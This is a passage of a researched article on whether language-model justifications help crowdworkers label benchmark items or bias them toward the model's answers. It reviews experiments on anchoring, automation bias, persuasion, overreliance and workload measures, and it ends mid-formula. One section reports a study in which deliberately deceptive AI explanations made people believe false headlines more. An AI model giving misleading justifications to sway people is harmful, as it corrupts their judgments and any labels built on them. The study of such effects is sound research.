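# Do model-written justifications help or bias the crowdworkers who label benchmark answers, and how can the effect be measured?

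## How benchmark answers are labelled, and what annotators can be shown

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Many of the recorded answers come from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific, usually without special training in the subject. Some projects now show these workers a language model's answer, and some add a justification, a short text in which the model argues for or against an answer. Papers also call this a rationale or an explanation. Researchers disagree about whether justifications help workers find the right answer or make them more likely to choose the model's answer, whether or not it is right.

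Benchmark items are usually multiple choice. Each has a question, a few options, and a benchmark label, which is the option that counts as correct. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is a widely used test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. Tel Aviv University distributes 12,102 of the questions. One of them asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and its benchmark label is "bedroom".

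A program scores a model by counting how often the model's choice matches the label. Inspect Evals' *CommonsenseQA*, a ready-to-run version of the test, measures accuracy this way. Every label is treated as correct, so a model that answers correctly loses the point wherever the label is wrong.

### From several workers to one label

Talmor and colleagues started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. A crowdworker saw one source concept and three related target concepts, and wrote three questions, each of which only one of the targets should answer. Workers then added two more wrong options per question, one from ConceptNet and one of their own. The conditions "without a car" and "in private" in the talk-radio question seem to come from this process, since they rule out places that would otherwise fit just as well. Two workers from a separate group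 then tried each question, and it stayed in the set if at least one of them chose the intended answer. This check removed 15% of the questions. The label is therefore the answer the question's writer intended, which at least one other worker also chose and a second may not have.

Other benchmarks use a majority vote. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Balepur and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in Social IQa, which asks about people's feelings and motives in short social scenes. Each label is the majority choice of five annotators. In some other benchmarks, workers are only asked to approve an answer. *mCSQA* (2024), a multilingual commonsense benchmark, first set aside the questions that a language model could answer. Two crowdworkers per language then saw each remaining question with its options and answer, and judged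 whether the answer followed. The question was kept only if they agreed.

How far these procedures can be trusted depends on what makes an answer correct. A calculation settles an arithmetic item, and a manual settles most questions about what a software command does. Questions about everyday situations can rarely be settled this way. A dropped glass will probably break, but it may bounce if it lands on a trampoline. Palta and colleagues took 250 items from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA and had five people rate each option separately, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). In 22.4% of the items, the option with the highest average rating was not the benchmark label. One item asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing better. "Proud" averaged 4.8 and "relieved" 4.2, yet "proud" is not the label. Some mismatches will be noise, since each option had only five ratings, but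 when the researchers read the mismatched items, they found many of them ambiguous.

For items of this kind, "correct" can hardly mean more than "what most people find most plausible". Anything that shifts annotators' judgment therefore shifts the correct answer too, and there is no independent proof or manual that could be used to detect the change.

### What a worker can be shown

The forms of assistance range from no model output to an argument for every option. The table shows each form for the talk-radio item.

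| Form of assistance | What the worker sees besides the question and its five options |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No model output. |
| The model's answer | "Bedroom." |
| The answer with a justification | "Bedroom", and a text: a bedroom is private, a person there can use a radio or phone undisturbed, and it is quiet enough to concentrate. |
| A justification with the answer withheld | The same reasoning without the word: the person needs a quiet, private place in which to use a radio or phone. |
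| Arguments for and against one answer | The text in favour of "bedroom", and one against it: many people share their bedroom, so privacy is uncertain, and they may have no radio there. |
| Option-by-option justifications | The text in favour of "bedroom", and a similar text for each of the other four options. |

The arguments for and against "bedroom" paraphrase texts that the language model GPT-4o wrote for Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*; the version with the answer withheld is an adaptation. Their prompt told GPT-4o to argue its assigned side "no matter what", in at most two sentences, and to be as creative as necessary. It managed both sides of the bedroom question without trouble. The mere existence of a fluent justification is thus no evidence that its answer is right, although a worker who sees only one side has no easy way of knowing that.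 (The people in this experiment were not choosing among five options. They rated one answer at a time, beside a text for it, a text against it or both, and the texts did shift their ratings.)

A worker shown only an answer can accept or reject it but has nothing to check. A justification adds claims, and how useful they are depends on the item. For a question about a software command, the justification might point to a documented behaviour that the worker can look up. For the talk-radio question, it can only describe circumstances, such as a shared bedroom, that would make the answer more or less likely if they were true. Palta and colleagues say that commonsense arguments in general introduce no new evidence.

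Showing annotators the model's reasoning without its answer is meant to stop them from copying the answer. It barely works on this item, because "a quiet, private place" nearly gives away "bedroom". Another approach is to show a justification for every option, which hides the model's preference. But workers then have to read five texts instead of one, and their pay usually depends on how fast they work.

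Most labelling tools that use justifications show a one-sided justification, a text arguing for the model's answer. The nine participants in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) sorted social-media posts about vaccination by moral theme. They saw model labels with explanations, and all called them extremely helpful. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) found that people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels and with one another. Neither result shows whether the labels improved, because a worker can find a text helpful and agree with it even when it is wrong.

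Even the condition in which annotators see no model output takes some effort to maintain, because a crowdworker can open a chatbot in another window. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a task page that disabled right-clicking and the copy shortcut for this reason. The study still rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, mainly because the worker's explanation was meaningless or obviously copied and pasted. Calling a label "unassisted" therefore rests partly on the assumption that the worker didn't use a model.

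### Justifications that annotators write themselves

The workers wrote those explanations themselves, but the literature uses "rationale" for both worker-written and model-written explanations. The difference matters because workers who must defend a label have to look for reasons, which a model's rationale would supply for them.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, measured how having to give a justification affects workers' judgments. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether web pages were relevant to a search query, and one version of the task also required them to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgment. The researchers compared the results with existing expert judgments for 700 pages. On relevant-or-not judgments, single workers were right 65% of the time in the plain task and 80% in the version with excerpts. With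 five workers' judgments combined, accuracy rose from 86% to 92%. The analysis behind these figures ignored the excerpts, so the gain came from requiring workers to provide them. Experienced workers took 29 seconds per page with excerpts and 27 without.

Part of the gain may come from which workers stayed. Workers chose how many pages to judge, and a careless one has less reason to continue when each page requires an excerpt. This hardly matters to a benchmark builder who only wants better labels, but it leaves open how much the writing itself improves a given person's judgment.

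McDonnell and colleagues also tested something closer to the third rung of the ladder, with a human in place of the model. They showed a second worker the first worker's label and excerpt and asked whether the label was right. These reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. This is encouraging for showing justifications, but the reviewers could find the excerpt on the page, and a model's free-written argument may not be traceable to a source in that way.

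### Random and systematic error

Labels can contain random or systematic errors. Random errors follow no pattern, as when one worker misreads the question and another clicks the wrong button, and combining several workers' answers removes many of them. Systematic errors occur when something leads many workers to err in the same direction on the same items. Adding more workers who are subject to the same influence does not help.

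When labels are used to score models, errors that favour one model do far more damage than random errors. Take a benchmark of 100 items on which model A truly gets 80 right and model B gets 90. Suppose ten labels are wrong. If the errors are random, each model loses about a tenth of its correct answers, leaving A near 72 and B near 81. Both scores are too low, but B is still ahead. Suppose instead that the workers saw model A's justifications, which persuaded them to accept ten of its twenty wrong answers, all on items that B got right. Model A then scores 90 and model B scores 80, so the same number of wrong labels has reversed the ranking.

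*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar pull toward the model, although with suggested labels rather than arguments. In an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks, crowdworkers who saw a model's suggestions moved toward the model's own distribution of labels. Models scored much higher against these labels than against labels from unassisted workers. Subjective tasks have no independent answer to show which labels were better, so some of the rise could in principle reflect better labels. But the higher scores are hard to interpret because a model influenced the labels used for scoring.

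### Two benchmarks, two procedures

Benchmark builders have handled this risk in opposite ways. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a test made up of questions with more than one correct option, drawn from fields such as law and biomedicine. Three experienced annotators, paid at least $35 an hour, checked 1,650 candidate questions, with at least two annotators per question. They saw each question with the source dataset's reference answer and four anonymous model answers, but no justifications. The guidelines warned that any of these answers might be wrong and asked annotators to solve the question independently before looking at them. However, the task template showed the answers together with the question, so it did not enforce this. When two annotators disagreed, a third saw the same material and both decisions, then either settled the label or discarded the question.

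The four answers came from Claude 3.7, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 and an OpenAI model. Xu and colleagues then used the labels to rank 27 models, and versions of all four ranked in the top eight. They may well deserve those ranks, as they were among the strongest models of early 2025. Testing whether the ranks reflect the models' ability or their answers' influence on the annotators would require a second set of labels, from annotators who never saw those answers.

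*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took the opposite approach with CSEBenchmark, a cybersecurity test. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 11,468 questions from textbooks, documentation and similar material, each with one supposedly correct answer. People with cybersecurity expertise then answered every question without access to the source material, so that mistakes in the sources could not mislead them. A senior expert reviewed a question only when the first expert's answer differed from the model's. This process found 1,726 faulty questions. The model's answer was simply wrong in 384 of them, more than one option was correct in 298, and no option was correct in 149.

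Because the experts worked out their own answers first, Wang and colleagues could count the model's mistakes, at least those the experts did not share. This took 672 hours of skilled work. Crowdworkers could not have been a cheaper substitute on material this specialised, judging by the human baseline for SATA-Bench, where non-experts on Mechanical Turk, allowed web search but not chatbots, picked the complete set of correct answers on only 17.9% of questions. Such low accuracy is a large part of why giving crowdworkers some help is appealing.

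Neither benchmark used justifications, and the people who made the labels were not ordinary crowdworkers. Opinion is divided on whether to show crowdworkers model-written justifications. One view is that a justification supplies facts and reasoning that crowdworkers lack, so they label more accurately with less effort. The opposing view is that a fluent argument persuades workers whether or not its conclusion is true, so the model's mistakes end up in the answer key. A third view is that workers should record their own label before they see any model output, so that a justification can still correct a slip but the unassisted label is kept.

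## The case that justifications help annotators

Supporters of justifications point out that crowdworkers have little time per question and nobody to ask. A justification gives them an argument to check, which may be easier than finding the answer from scratch. It may also show them something they missed, help different workers apply the guidelines the same way, and leave them more attention for the hard questions. Each of these claims is true only for some kinds of item.

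### Checking an answer instead of finding it

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Its main example is a maze. Finding out whether any path leads to the exit can take a long search, but once someone has drawn a path, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science also have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

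In the ideal case, justifications improve accuracy a lot. Suppose a model is right on 80% of items and a worker alone on 60%, and the justifications let the worker tell with certainty which of the model's answers are right. The worker accepts those and solves the other 20% unaided. If the worker gets 60% of these right too, accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92, higher than either alone. This is optimistic, because questions the model gets wrong are probably harder for people as well. But a worker who blindly copied the model would also improve, from 60% to 80%. Higher accuracy with a model's help, which people have shown on questions from the LSAT (the US law-school admission test), is therefore not enough to show that they checked the model's answers.

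Whether workers can use a justification to check an answer depends on the item. Fok and Weld give two examples of a model highlighting text to support its answer. In the first, a passage from a trusted source gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace, which is enough to verify where he was born. In the second, the model highlights a sentence praising a film's special effects. That is not enough to verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may conclude, as in their example, that the film was terrible. The verification argument therefore applies to benchmark items that involve calculations, text the worker can see, or facts with a source the worker can open, but not to everyday-knowledge questions such as the talk-radio one.

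The worker must also know enough to recognise a correct argument. Fok and Weld take this condition from psychological research on groups, where a member with the right answer can persuade the others only if they can follow the demonstration. Most crowdworkers can follow a line of arithmetic, but few could tell a sound claim about drug metabolism from an invented one without looking it up.

Multiple-choice questions ask for the best option, and even a sound argument for one option leaves the others unexamined. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They expect, but did not test, that showing the path to the model's chosen exit would help little, since the person still has to measure the other two. They expect that showing the shortest path to all three would help.

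Fok and Weld's survey of earlier experiments fits their argument. It lists 29 results, and in five of them the explanations allowed people to verify answers, on tasks such as trivia questions and mazes. In all five, people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the model's answer and its confidence. The pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already known. It also isn't obvious which explanations should count. Written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts appear in both groups, apparently because one of the two experiments let people interact with the model.

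### Missed readings, shared guidelines and spare attention

A justification can also point out something in the item that the annotator missed. *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* describes a tweet that begins "Surprise:" and reports that Fox News hosts follow strict COVID rules while telling viewers that masks and vaccines are liberal plots. GPT-4o labelled the tweet's moral theme as fairness and cheating, and explained that it presents the hosts as hypocrites. An annotator who read the tweet as plain news could miss this, but would probably recognise it once told. The benefit should be greatest for irony, negation, technical terms and long texts, where the correct reading is easy to miss but can be confirmed easily once someone points it out.

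A model can also supply a reading that the text doesn't support. Another tweet said only that the Pentagon would require COVID vaccination for all troops by September 15. GPT-4o chose authority as the moral theme and wrote that the Pentagon was acting to protect the troops' health. The researchers point out that the tweet states a fact and makes no explicit moral judgment.

Some labels depend on convention more than on fact. For example, workers who read the same instructions will draw the line between "negative" and "extremely negative" in different places. If the justifications apply the rule consistently, workers may learn it from them. In *Prompting in the Dark*, 20 people wrote and revised instructions for a model that sorted tweets into five grades of sentiment, then labelled 50 tweets by hand. Agreement on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.333 among those who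 had seen the model's explanations and 0.193 among the others.

Such convergence helps only if the model applies the rule that the benchmark's designers intended. This experiment had no intended rule. Participants were supposed to follow their own judgment, and the researchers took the higher agreement as a sign that the explanations had drawn people toward the model's behaviour.

The claim about spare attention is that justifications let a worker confirm the easy questions in a batch within a few seconds, leaving more time and concentration for the hard ones. This requires a batch of mixed difficulty, a worker who can tell which questions are hard, and a reason to spend the saved effort on the same batch. Crowdworkers are paid by the task, so a worker who saves five minutes may sensibly start another job instead. This is the least supported part of the case, because studies of effort in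 labelling usually report averages over a session, which cannot show where the saved effort went.

### How researchers measure cognitive load

Researchers usually call this effort cognitive load, meaning the mental work a task demands of a person relative to how much that person can do at once. The term has no agreed definition. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions of "mental workload", a term many papers use interchangeably with cognitive load. Some of these definitions locate the load in the task, others in the person's effort or performance.

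The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based on 16 experiments that ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and their own performance. They also go through the 15 possible pairs of these and choose, for each pair, which of the two contributed more to their workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight *w*. With *r* for the rating, the overall score is

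(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Many studies skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which can change the result considerably. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, had seven people fill in the full version after a chart-reading task. Their average score was 65.29 with the weights and 51.81 without them.

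*Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* notes that people normally fill in the questionnaire at the end, so it cannot capture changes from moment to moment. Forty-five easy items and five exhausting ones may produce the same score as fifty moderate ones. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, adds that a very different task just beforehand can influence the ratings, and that the ratings need not match performance. People can find a monitoring task that looks undemanding very taxing because it is boring, and approving a long run of correct model answers is a similar task. Babaei and colleagues tested the questionnaire in a controlled experiment on a typical computer task and found little evidence that it detects the differences that matter to researchers in the field, or that it agrees with other measures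 of workload.

Another weakness for labelling is that the performance scale records how well people think they did, so a worker who has come to believe a wrong answer will report having done well.

Time per item is more objective than self-reported difficulty, but it is ambiguous. A worker may be quick because the justification made the answer easy to confirm, or because they accepted the answer without reading anything. A slow worker may have found the question hard or been interrupted. Self-reported difficulty, typically one rating from "very easy" to "very hard", takes seconds to collect, but it does not show what made the task hard. Workers who have only done the task with justifications can only guess how hard it would have been without them. Neither measure shows whether the labels are correct.

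### Two studies of effort in labelling

*Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* has the most enthusiastic reports that model help makes annotation easier. Nine unpaid annotators from the researchers' academic networks, five of whom did research in language processing or computational social science, worked through 150 tweets in batches of 50. For each tweet, they saw GPT-4o's label for the moral theme, its labels for who was helping or harming whom, and an explanation of both. They could accept GPT-4o's answers with a "yes" or enter their own labels. In a survey, eight of the nine called the task hard or very hard without the labels and explanations, and eight called it easy with them. The paper also reports that annotators felt over 60% less exhausted and needed at least 50% less time.

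This is weak evidence about justifications. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to an unassisted group. The difficulty ratings compared having no help with having both labels and explanations, so the labels alone may have made the task feel easier. The paper lists times of 30 to 90 minutes per batch but gives no unassisted times for comparison. The participants were also volunteers testing a new tool built by people in their own network, and the paper itself mentions novelty bias.

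The paper also briefly describes a more direct comparison of labeling with and without explanations. The majority of annotators accepted the model's labels 64.81% of the time when they did not see explanations and 90.79% of the time when they did. The paper calls this rate the model's "accuracy", but we can't tell from these figures whether the extra acceptances were correct, because the annotators' own votes were the only standard.

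*Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled comparison, although its annotators saw no justifications. For each of about 480 Reddit comments, GPT-4 started with a list of 30 emotions and removed those it judged definitely absent, which cut the list by more than 70%. Three groups of 29 crowdworkers then labelled the same comments. One group chose from GPT-4's shortened lists, one from all 30 emotions, and one from a fixed list of 11.

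Workers took an average of 17.41 seconds per comment with the lists GPT-4 had shortened, 18.02 seconds with the fixed list of 11, and 25.04 seconds with the full list, so GPT-4's filtering saved about 30% of the time compared with the full list. On a NASA-TLX workload questionnaire that left out the question on time pressure, workers reported more mental demand with the full list than with the fixed list, but effort and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups.

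Annotators saved time because they had fewer options to consider, whereas a justification gives them more to read. Niu and colleagues' result therefore supports the idea that a model can make labelling easier, but not the claim that its justifications do. Not every kind of help saves time, either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowdworkers who saw suggested labels were no faster. Niu and colleagues' filtering also removed about one in ten of the labels that annotators chose from the full list, so workers given the shortened list could not have selected them.

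### When checking is worth the effort

Less effort is a benefit only if workers still check the answers. A worker who accepts every answer unread would also finish quickly and find the task easy, which are the results supporters cite. Reading a justification also takes effort. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 60-word justification takes 15 seconds to read, nearly as long as Niu and colleagues' annotators spent on a whole comment with the shortened list.

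*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives an account of when people will make the effort to check a model's answer. Someone who sees the answer can accept it, check it, or do the task alone, and will tend to choose whichever option offers the best return for the effort. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, if checking takes much less effort than doing the task alone and a correct answer is worth something to the person.

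They tested this in five studies with 731 crowdworkers on Prolific. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. When the researchers replaced the highlighting with written directions ("left, left, up"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation at all. The directions described the same path but took more work to follow.

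In another of the studies, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. A rough calculation may explain why. Suppose that checking raises a worker's accuracy from the model's 80% to 95%. With a 1-cent bonus, checking earns the worker an extra 0.15 cents on average, which pays for about half a second of work at the studies' standard rate of $4 for 20 minutes. With a 50-cent bonus, it pays for more than 22 seconds. People evidently care about more than money, since the highlighted paths reduced overreliance even among participants who received no bonus. Still, workers have less financial reason to look for mistakes as the model improves. If the model were right 94% of the time, checking would add only one percentage point, and even the 50-cent bonus would pay for only a second and a half.

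*Prompting in the Dark* applies this account to text labelling. Its researchers expected that, except with very complex texts, reading a text and then an explanation would take more effort than reading the text and choosing a label. Their participants wanted the explanations but found them too long. Participants also wrote instructions for the model, which were scored against the participants' own final labels. Over the session, the instructions' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.3% among people who saw explanations and rose from 51.0% to 53.5% among people who did not. The groups had eight and twelve people, and the twelve included two who had turned the explanations off, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

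When one version of the maze experiment made mistakes more visible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong answers, though only 15 people saw this version. The researchers could colour the path because a program can detect a wall, but nothing comparable marks where a written argument goes wrong. On the cost-benefit account, a benchmark builder should show justifications only for items that are slow to solve and quick to check, and should pay extra for correct answers, at least on items whose answers are already known.

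## The case that justifications bias annotators

Critics of justifications worry that some workers will accept a wrong answer without checking it, and that others will check it and still be convinced. Researchers have at least four explanations: anchoring, automation bias, persuasion by a fluent argument, and accepting an answer to save effort. Papers often don't distinguish between these, although they call for different remedies. Paying workers more might help if they are saving effort, for example, but would do little if the argument has persuaded them.

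### Four explanations for one wrong label

Anchoring is the tendency of a first-seen answer to shift a later judgment toward it by more than the information in it warrants. Tversky and Kahneman describe the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

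A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any shift in people's estimates toward it is an error of judgment. The idea applies less directly to benchmark labels. *Judgment under Uncertainty* presents anchoring mainly as a feature of numerical estimates, where people start at the anchor and adjust too little. A worker choosing among five options cannot adjust partway from one to another. Rating each option's plausibility from 1 to 5 is closer to the original case.

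Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an answer because an automated system produced it. Persuasion is different because the worker reads the argument and believes it. People may respond more to an argument's length and polish than to its substance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people explanations written by language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

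Workers may also accept an answer because that is the quickest way to finish. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged AI-generated answers with a source document at hand. Those who also had a language model's explanation accepted more answers, including lists and summaries, which are harder to verify. The researchers suggest that people were avoiding effort, but they did not test this directly.

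The four explanations differ in what should happen to the pull of a wrong answer when the task changes:

| Explanation | Worker sees the answer without reasons | Worker has no cause to trust the source | Accepting takes as much work as rejecting | Worker answers before seeing the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stays | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
| Automation bias | Stays | Weakens | Stays | Stays |
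| Persuasion | Disappears | Mostly stays | Stays | Stays |
| Effort-saving | Stays | Mostly stays | Disappears | Disappears |

Of the four possible causes, only persuasion requires a justification. If one of the other three is responsible, a bare answer should mislead workers about as much as an answer with reasons. Several causes can operate at once, so an experiment that changes one feature of the task can at best show how much of the bias depends on that feature.

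### Wrong verdicts with and without reasons

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, compared wrong AI verdicts with and without reasons, although participants rated their own beliefs instead of labeling benchmark items. The study asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had screened.

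In the researchers' regression, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. The verdict alone therefore produced about 70% of the total effect for both kinds of headline. For trivia, wrong verdicts influenced people considerably, but adding reasons had no measurable effect.

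Deference to the AI and, for headlines, some persuasion explain this better than anchoring or effort-saving. Participants had already given their own rating, and the revision slider started there, so leaving it alone took the least effort. People who reported more trust in the AI moved their ratings further when it gave a verdict without reasons, as automation bias predicts, though they answered the trust questions after the task and may have been describing what they had just done. Reasons that did not logically support the verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines, as persuasion predicts.

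Danry and colleagues suspect that people need less convincing about trivia than about headlines because they have little personal stake in it. Benchmark questions may be more like the trivia, since a crowdworker also has little stake in a question such as where a person without a car listens to the radio.

### Planted errors in emissions tables

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these experiments to use an actual labelling task. The researchers recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States through Prolific and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value that supposedly came from an AI, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from its purchased electricity, and Scope 3 those elsewhere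 in its supply chain.) The workers saw no justification for the value. The researchers had written the values themselves, which let them include planted errors, deliberately wrong answers that test whether annotators catch them. Experts had already established the correct values.

The experiment varied three things, each with two settings, giving eight groups. Workers who rejected a value either had to type in the correct one or did not. The AI's first three values were either all right or all wrong. Half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a right one.

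They separated two kinds of mistake:

undercorrection = wrong values accepted / all wrong values

overcorrection = right values rejected / all right values

The undercorrection rate measures how often annotators rely too much on the model. The distinction between undercorrection and overcorrection matters for benchmarks because undercorrection leaves the model's errors in the labels, while overcorrection discards answers the model had right.

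When workers had to type in a correct value, they rejected fewer of the AI's values. They accepted more wrong ones, as the effort-saving account predicts, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%. This difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for the other conditions and the workers' characteristics, but the drop in rejections remained. The extra typing seems to have changed the kind of mistakes workers made more than the number. A benchmark builder who looked only at accuracy would miss that more of the remaining errors were the AI's own.

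Workers' trust in the last seven values did not noticeably depend on whether the first three were right or wrong. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. That would fit anchoring, since payment did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, but the bonus was too small to test that explanation. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence for the whole task, far less than the bonus that reduced overreliance in the maze experiments.

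Workers' attitudes toward AI and automation were the best predictor of their performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions on the subject. The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong values, rejected more right ones, and were more accurate overall. Workers who had not taken the survey behaved much like the AI-friendly half. This is the experiment's best evidence for automation bias, but it is correlational, and the mix of items favoured sceptics. Four of the seven values were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would score 57%, and one who accepted everything would score 43%. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same scepticism could easily have lowered accuracy.

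Workers caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope, which they could find by looking at the table, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions in the instructions. Each figure comes from a handful of tables at most, but the pattern fits the argument that people can correct a model only where they can check it.

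In another table, the AI's value was correct, but workers could recognize this only if they knew that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two different ways. Only 21% of workers accepted the value. Most would have accepted it if they had simply deferred to the AI, so misunderstanding the rules can evidently lead people to disagree with the model as well as agree with it.

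Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI values, which they list as a limitation. Some workers who accepted a wrong value might have picked the same value on their own, particularly where they misunderstood a definition. The experiment shows which of the AI's errors human reviewers accepted, but not how many of those errors they would have made without the AI. Since the workers saw only values, it also can't show whether justifications would have increased or reduced their errors.

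### Right answers with wrong reasons

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, did include an unaided group and used model-written explanations. Their 160 participants, also from Prolific, classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Forty worked alone, and another forty saw GPT-4o's answer. The other two groups of forty saw the answer with an explanation of up to three sentences, which was correct for one group and wrong for the other. The wrong explanations referred to things visible in the photograph but gave reasons that belonged to a different style. GPT-4o's answer was always right.

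| What participants saw | Accuracy on 12 buildings | Accuracy on 6 later buildings without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| The right answer | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| The right answer with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| The right answer with a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

People who saw a wrong explanation were significantly less accurate than people who saw a correct one. They were also 1.9 points less accurate than people who saw only the answer, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing the answer alone had raised accuracy by 27 points. Participants apparently followed the answer and gave less weight to the reasons, even when the reasons pointed to another style.

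This supports the bias case less than the paper's title suggests. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment could not show whether an explanation leads people to accept a wrong answer. It shows only that a bad explanation can cancel the benefit of a good one.

Spitzer and colleagues were more interested in what people had learned. On the later buildings, the group shown wrong explanations again did worse than the group shown correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness. The group shown wrong explanations averaged 54.6%, while people who had seen only the answers averaged 62.4%, a difference that just reached significance.

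If this effect is real, it matters for labelling because crowdworkers often label many similar items in a row. A worker who learns a wrong rule from one justification may apply it to the next fifty questions. Checking the first question's label may not reveal the problem, since that label can still be correct.

### When a changed label is a biased one

Supporters of justifications can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that a good argument should change people's minds. A justification helps if it points out that a worker has misread the question and the worker then switches to the right answer. Counting only how often workers move toward the model's answer does not separate these corrections from cases in which the model misled someone.

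*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations increased people's agreement with the AI mainly when it was right. On LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, against 62.5% for people who saw only the answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, against 27.5%, and their overall accuracy was 72.5%, against 48.5%.

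Even following a model blindly can be reasonable, because its answer usually carries information, unlike the wheel of fortune. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) makes this point about language models that were given an anchor for a quantity they could not have known. The models returned the anchor almost unchanged, which may have been a sensible use of the only information they had. Likewise, a worker who knows that the model is right more often than they are would do well to copy its answers.

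Labels that simply repeat a model's answers are useless for scoring that model, which would get 100%. "Bias" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024), a short review of bias among annotators, describes cognitive bias as a departure from rational judgment. A benchmark builder cares more about whether errors in the labels favor a particular model, which can happen even when the workers are perfectly rational.

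A shift is a difference between assisted and unassisted labels, so measuring one requires a comparable group of workers who saw no model output. To show that the labels are biased, a study must also show that the shift goes toward the model's answer on items where that answer is wrong. This usually requires reference labels, answers that someone has established independently of the workers. Overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose the model is right on a share *a* of the items, and that justifications raise acceptance of its right answers by *r* and of its wrong answers by *w*. If workers who reject a wrong answer always find the right one, accuracy changes by

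*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *w*.

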